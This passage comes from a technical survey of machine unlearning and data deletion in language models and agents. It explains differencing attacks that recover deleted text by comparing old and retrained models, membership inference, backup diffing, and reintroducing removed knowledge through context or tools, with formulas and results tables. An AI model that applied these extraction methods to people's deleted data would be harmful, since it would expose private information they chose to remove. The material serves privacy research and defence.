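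Yao and colleagues prevent this by simulating consequential actions during the replay, so no real payment or booking takes place. Other systems log what the agent has already done and check new actions against the log. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews several of these systems and notes that they all still depend on how the outside service treats actions it has already received.

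Preventing repeats still leaves the replayed agent with a false picture of the world. Its state is as if it had never booked the courier, but a parcel is on its way to Mill Lane. If the courier calls, the agent will not know why, and it may book a second delivery once the user gives it a new address. A log of past actions would prevent this mistake, but the log that Zheng and colleagues propose includes the details of each request, which for this booking include the home address.

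## Recovery after exact deletion, from earlier copies and outside sources

Even after an exact deletion from an agent's current weights and memory store, the information can survive in a log of past actions, a backup, an earlier downloaded copy of the model, or a web page. Anyone with access to one of these may recover it.

### Comparing models from before and after a deletion

Suppose a company publishes the total salary of five employees, 200 thousand, then deletes one employee's salary and publishes the new total, 140 thousand. The new total is exactly what the company would have published if it had never had the deleted salary. But anyone who saw both totals can subtract to learn that the salary was 60 thousand. Cohen and colleagues call this a differencing attack and note that even perfect retraining is known to allow it.

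Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, built a differencing attack for language models. The attacker needs access to both the original model and the one retrained without the deleted text. People often keep old copies of models with public weights. With a closed model, an attacker may have saved its logits, the scores it gives to each possible next token, during an earlier attempt to extract data. The attacker also needs to know the start of the deleted text, such as a patient's name and birth date.

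The attack treats the old model as the retrained model plus some further training on the deleted text. Let p_old and p_new be the probabilities that the old and retrained models give to the next token, and let q be its probability in the deleted text. Wu and colleagues assume that

p_old is proportional to p_new^(1−λ) · q^λ,

where λ is between 0 and 1 and is larger if the old model trained on the text for longer. Solving for q gives, up to a constant,

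log q = log p_new + w (log p_old − log p_new), with w = 1/λ.

With w = 1, the score is the old model's probability. A larger w exaggerates whatever the deletion changed. Suppose the old model gives "High Street" a probability of 0.40 and "Mill Lane" 0.30, while the retrained model gives them 0.45 and 0.05. The old model would output "High Street", which is common in other people's addresses too. With w = 2, each street's score is p_old² / p_new, which is about 0.36 for "High Street" and 1.8 for "Mill Lane", so the attacker recovers the deleted street. Very unlikely tokens can also get high scores by accident, so the attack considers only tokens that are reasonably likely under the old model.

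Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on several datasets, including TOFU and MUSE, a benchmark of BBC news articles. To delete 10% of the data, they fine-tuned again from the pre-trained weights without it. The table shows the share of deleted passages that each method recovered in full, given the question in TOFU or the first half of the text in MUSE.

| Dataset and model | Retrained model only | Old model only | Both models |
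|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| MUSE, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |

The retrained model almost never reproduced the deleted text by itself, as expected after exact deletion. Much of the recovery came from the old model, which an attacker with a saved copy could have used anyway. But the deletion made that copy more useful. It more than doubled the recovery rate on MUSE with Phi-1.5, and raised it from 14% to 21% on 1,000 invented patient records. The gains were smaller when the old model had trained for longer, because it could reproduce more of the text unaided.

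Wu and colleagues chose w by checking which value recovered the most text on MUSE. An attacker without the answers would have to choose it another way, although the same values also worked on the other datasets.

They tested two defences. Adding unrelated text to the retraining data, up to ten times as much as they had deleted, reduced recovery only slightly. Adding enough noise during retraining made the attack little better than using the old model alone, but the new model then lost most of what it had learned in fine-tuning. Neither defence can reduce what an attacker can recover from the old model alone. A certificate wouldn't rule out the attack either, since exact retraining already satisfies the (ε, δ) bound with both at zero.

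In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020), Chen, Zhang and colleagues had earlier used the same kind of comparison for membership inference, which tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. They trained imitation models with and without certain records, then used these models to train a classifier to recognize how deletion changes a model's confidence. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a deleted record above one the operator never used. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

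For a decision tree that predicted people's income, an attack on the original model alone had an AUC of 0.50, and comparing the models from before and after the deletion raised it to 0.88. For a large image classifier, the AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.88, but for a small network trained on handwritten digits it barely changed. The decision tree's result is the most worrying, because the original model revealed almost nothing about who was in its data until a deletion request led to a second model that could be compared with it.

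The attack worked less well against SISA with five shards. Chen and colleagues suggest that averaging the five models' confidence values hides the change in the one the operator retrained. The protection comes from the averaging and not from exact deletion, since full retraining is just as exact and was more vulnerable. Deleting records in batches also helped. When the operator deleted ten of 5,000 records together, one attack's AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.84. Publishing only the predicted label made the attack little better than guessing.

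### Comparing a backup with the current store

An attacker who has copies of a memory store from before and after a deletion can find the deleted note without statistics. Suppose Sunday's backup has 2,000 notes and Monday's file has 1,999. An ordinary file-comparison program will print the missing note, "Home address: 12 Mill Lane", word for word, even if the attacker doesn't know how it begins. The backup alone also contains the address, but the comparison shows which note somebody wanted to remove.

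Under deletion-as-control, a backup held by the company that runs the agent is part of the company's stored state, so the company has to remove the address there too. The same applies to version histories, such as those that let SurrealDB users search data as it stood at a past date. A company that restores an old backup must also repeat every deletion made since that backup. It can do this from a list of record identifiers, without keeping the deleted content.

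Once the company has erased the record from every copy, nobody can recover it by comparing versions. Erasing every copy is much harder with open-weight models, because anyone may have downloaded the old weights. Memory stores are usually private, so an operator has a better chance of finding all the copies. But an attacker who obtains a copy the operator missed gets the whole record, rather than a 13% or 44% chance of reconstructing it.

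Comparing the summaries from before and after a deletion can reveal retained information as well as deleted information. In the earlier example, the rewritten summary had a nut allergy in place of the home address. Someone who sees both versions learns the deleted address and the allergy, which the old summary had left out. If several people share the agent, the person with the allergy might be someone who never requested a deletion.

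### Exposing people who did not ask for deletion

Cohen and colleagues prove that repeated exact deletions can expose almost an entire dataset. Their proof builds on a simpler attack on a dataset whose entries are numbers from 1 to n. The operator publishes the total of how many of these numbers occur 2, 5, 8 or any other number of times that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. One person's entry changes this total by at most one, so the operator could safely publish it once with a little noise.

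Suppose an attacker controls 30 entries for each number and wants to know whether a stranger contributed a 7. At first, every number occurs 30 or 31 times, so the published count is 0. The attacker then deletes two of their own 7s, leaving 28, or 29 if the stranger contributed one. Only 29 has a remainder of 2, so the correct count is now 1 if the stranger contributed a 7 and 0 otherwise. Deleting one more 7 returns the count to 0, and the attacker can move on to the next number.

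If the operator adds noise to every answer, the attacker can ask about large groups of numbers instead and combine the overlapping answers. This recovers nearly all of the other people's entries unless the error in each answer is large, on the order of √n. Cohen and colleagues then change the task so that the attacker needs to control only a few entries.

Few real systems would publish such a count, and the exposure in ordinary classifiers seems much smaller. Chen and colleagues also tried to identify records that stayed in the training data after someone else's data was deleted. Access to both models helped, but the AUC was below 0.6 for every model they tested.

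For totals, Cohen and colleagues' remedy is for the operator to publish one noisy total, such as 203 instead of 200, and then subtract each deleted value from it. Deleting a salary of 60 gives 143. The new total reveals nothing more about the people who stay, because anyone could calculate it from the old total and the deleted salary. But anyone who saw both totals can work out the deleted salary. Cohen and colleagues argue that people should be free to accept this risk when they delete their own data, but someone who deletes a salary to keep it private would probably not accept it. Protecting the deleted values too requires an error that grows with the number of deletions.

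### Information supplied from outside

Even if no old copy survives, someone can give the information to the agent again. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) was the first to state this problem clearly. It defines "ununlearning" as bringing removed knowledge back by putting it in the model's context, without changing the weights.

In their example, a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is a big striped animal that gallops. The developer uses exact unlearning to remove the concept of a tiger, but keeps "big", "striped" and "cat" because they have other uses. A user can then tell the model that a tiger is a big striped cat and ask it questions about tigers. Removing those other concepts as well would damage what the model has learned about zebras.

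The argument applies to every unlearning method. No method can remove a concept more thoroughly than never training on it, and even a model that never trained on the concept can learn it from context. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants to prevent a model from doing something must also filter its inputs and outputs. They accept that filters have limits too, since a user can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts.

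The argument covers only dangerous or forbidden knowledge, not privacy. The distinction matters because a capable model can work out some dangerous knowledge from general principles, but it can work out that a particular person lives at 12 Mill Lane only if the context contains the answer or strong clues to it.

*UnUnlearning* has no experiments, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the idea on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one model from scratch on 550 billion tokens of ordinary text, and others on the same text after filtering out documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models are close to what exact unlearning of those documents would produce, although the researchers repeated a little of the remaining text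 to keep the amount of training equal. The study therefore had the control that Deeb and Roger lacked, a model whose pre-training never included the forgotten material.

The filtered models passed the relearning tests that gradient-based methods usually fail. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on unrelated Wikipedia text, and the models' scores on the removed topics did not rise. The same training quickly undid Circuit Breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activations on forbidden topics. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed topics. Earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

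O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models trained on filtered data on each question, with and without the abstract. The models performed well with the abstract in the context, and much better than without it. Adding Circuit Breaking stopped them from using the abstract, but an attacker could overcome the combination of filtering and Circuit Breaking by first fine-tuning the model.

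The tests used fairly small models and multiple-choice questions, and a stronger attack might recover more. Still, the two results are compatible, because never training on the documents left little for a cue to recover but did not affect the model's ability to read. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this can be useful for a model whose weights are private, because the provider could keep sensitive material in a database and let only trusted users' sessions search it.

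### Weights, memory and search in one agent

An agent can fetch outside information by itself. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, treat weights, persistent memory and tools as three channels through which forgotten information can reach an agent's answers. For their benchmark, which extends TOFU, they fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on facts about each of 200 invented authors, then used three gradient-based methods to unlearn the facts about ten of them. Some versions of the agent could also use a memory store, a search tool over a fixed set of local web pages, or both.

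The table shows average scores over the six unlearned models. Each score measures how many words the agent's answer shares with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the agent could use | Forgotten authors | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 29.7 | 34.9 |
| Weights and memory | 33.7 | 56.8 |
| Weights and search | 12.9 | 17.3 |
| Weights, memory and search | 20.6 | 39.8 |

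Memory raised the score on forgotten authors for five of the six models. In the clearest case, a Qwen3 model scored 16.8 with its weights alone, 30.1 with memory, and 36.9 with both memory and search. The model almost never called the search tool when it had both, so the rise can't have come from search. Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore answers that unlearning removed from the weights.

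That conclusion depends on what was in the store, and the paper is inconsistent about this. One passage describes building the memories and web pages from the profiles of all 200 authors, but according to a figure caption, neither source has any record of the forgotten ones. The scores fit the caption somewhat better. Memory raised the average score by about 22 points for the other authors and only 4 for the forgotten ones. If the store had held equally good notes on both groups, the two increases should have been closer. Even without notes on the forgotten authors, notes about the others could have raised their score slightly by supplying common words.

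The tests with search don't show agents regaining forgotten facts through tools either. Search lowered scores on both groups of authors, mostly because the agents used it badly. With search alone, the Qwen3 models gave no answer to between 24% and 58% of the questions. In one example, a model searched for an author called Raven Marais but described a different author's childhood in its answer.

The main comparison also does not include an agent that had never received the forgotten facts. *Deep Ignorance* is therefore better evidence that an exactly unlearned model can use information that a tool brings back, even though its experiments supplied the text directly in the context rather than through a tool.

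Lin and colleagues define successful unlearning as keeping the information hard to recover by any permitted route. If the permitted routes include a search engine and a public page lists the user's address, an agent could fail this definition even after exact deletion. They also want the agent to unlearn the habit of looking for the information. Exact deletion requires this only in part. If the agent saved a link to the page while it had the address, exact deletion should also remove that link as a derived artifact. But an agent that had never known the address would still search for it when asked, so making the agent refuse would move it away from this counterfactual.

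### Telling relearning from learning again

A deleted fact can return through relearning, in which a cue that does not contain the fact revives something the system had kept, as when Hu and colleagues recovered a missing book title. The system can also learn the fact again from a new source. Only relearning is evidence that the deletion was not exact.

A test can separate them by changing what the source contains. The operator first plants a random value, such as a house number, in the agent's memory, lets the agent work with it and then deletes it. A second agent goes through the same tasks without ever receiving the value. Both agents then get the same web pages, in three versions:

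- a page about Mill Lane that does not give the house number
- a page that gives the deleted number, 12
- a page that gives a different number, 31.

| Page | Agent that never had the number | Agent after exact deletion | Agent with residue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No number | Doesn't know | Doesn't know | May answer 12 |
| Number 12 | Answers 12 | Answers 12 | Answers 12 |
| Number 31 | Answers 31 | Answers 31 | May answer 12 |

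When the page gives the right number, 12, every agent can read it there, so their answers don't distinguish them. If an agent answers 12 after reading a page that omits the number or gives 31, the number must have come from residue or a lucky guess. Using many random values makes guessing an unlikely explanation. An agent with residue might still trust the page and answer 31, so that answer alone does not prove that the deletion was exact.

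Comparing the agents' searches is also useful. If both find the page with the right number, but the agent that used to have the number goes straight there while the other needs five searches, the first agent has probably kept a link or a useful search phrase. To trace such cases, an evaluator needs to record which memory or page each answer came from, as Lin and colleagues' benchmark does.

The same distinction applies to fine-tuning. Reviving a fact by training on unrelated text is relearning, but if the text contains the fact, the model may be learning it from that text. If a model trained on filtered data eventually learned biology from 300 million tokens of biology papers, that would not show that the filter had failed.

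The agent may keep a fact it relearned from an independent source, even if that source is someone else's copy of the user's own post, such as Bob's repost.

### Should unlearning control outputs instead?

Alkhatib and colleagues argue that unlearning should provide guarantees about a model's outputs instead of matching a retrained model. Their main evidence is that retrained models can still produce unwanted outputs. An image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures produced recognisable images of SpongeBob SquarePants, although its developers had tried to exclude copyrighted images. In another example, retraining an image classifier without a set of photographs reduced its accuracy on them from 84% to 33%. But when the classifier gave a list of plausible labels instead of a single one, the share of those photographs for which the list omitted the correct label rose only from 6%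 to 8%.

They also object that small changes in weights can cause large changes in behaviour. When they changed the first-layer weights of five image classifiers, moving each model's weights by at most 2% overall, accuracy fell by 12 to 82 percentage points. This is a good argument against judging unlearning by the distance between weights, but a much weaker one against certified unlearning, because the (ε, δ) bound also limits how differently the unlearned and retrained models behave.

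Under their alternative, the operator first defines which outputs are acceptable. The unlearned model must then satisfy

Pr[acceptable output on retained data] ≥ 1 − α

Pr[unacceptable output on forgotten data] ≥ β.

"Unacceptable" here means failing the test that the model should pass on retained data, for example by not giving the correct answer. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.99, an assistant would answer at least 95% of ordinary questions correctly and fail to give the deleted address at least 99% of the time. The operator can meet these targets by any method, including retraining, filters or changes to the weights, and can check the result statistically on test questions.

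Such a guarantee is easier for a user to understand than ε and δ, and an outsider with suitable test questions could check it without seeing the training process. But it depends on the test questions resembling the ones people later ask, and Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true when someone is trying to extract the address. Even a 1% failure rate may be too high, because if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 300 times would have about a 95% chance of getting the address.

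Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, agree that removing data does not guarantee what a model will output. A model trained without any copyrighted image of Spiderman could still draw something that resembles him. But they treat removing data and suppressing outputs as separate goals, and doubt that either can guarantee full legal compliance. A request to delete personal data may have nothing to do with what the model outputs. For illegal material in a training set, removal may be necessary even though it isn't sufficient. Suppression is also limited, because no filter can anticipate everything people might do with an output that looks harmless.

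Bogen and colleagues also contrast models with databases, where an operator can find a record and delete it. An operator can do the same in an agent's memory store, but the deletion doesn't stop the agent from later reading the information elsewhere or inferring it.

The disagreement is over whether similarity to a retrained model should be the main goal of the whole field. Alkhatib and colleagues argue that it should not, but they concede that data-protection law is mainly about how organisations process data, so guarantees about outputs may not satisfy it. They also want separate research on preventing people from extracting training data from weights.

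Their argument is persuasive when the aim is to prevent a particular output. But exact removal also respects withdrawn consent, and it leaves nothing for a cue or further training to revive, so anyone who wants the information must get it elsewhere. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that this is hard when the missing knowledge is large and specialised. A home address on a public web page is easy to find again.

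The two standards can require opposite behaviour. Suppose the user deletes the address 12 Mill Lane, moves away, then moves back a year later and asks for a delivery there. After an exact deletion, the agent would use the address like any other. An agent that must never output the deleted address would have to refuse, unless its operator had written an exception for the user.
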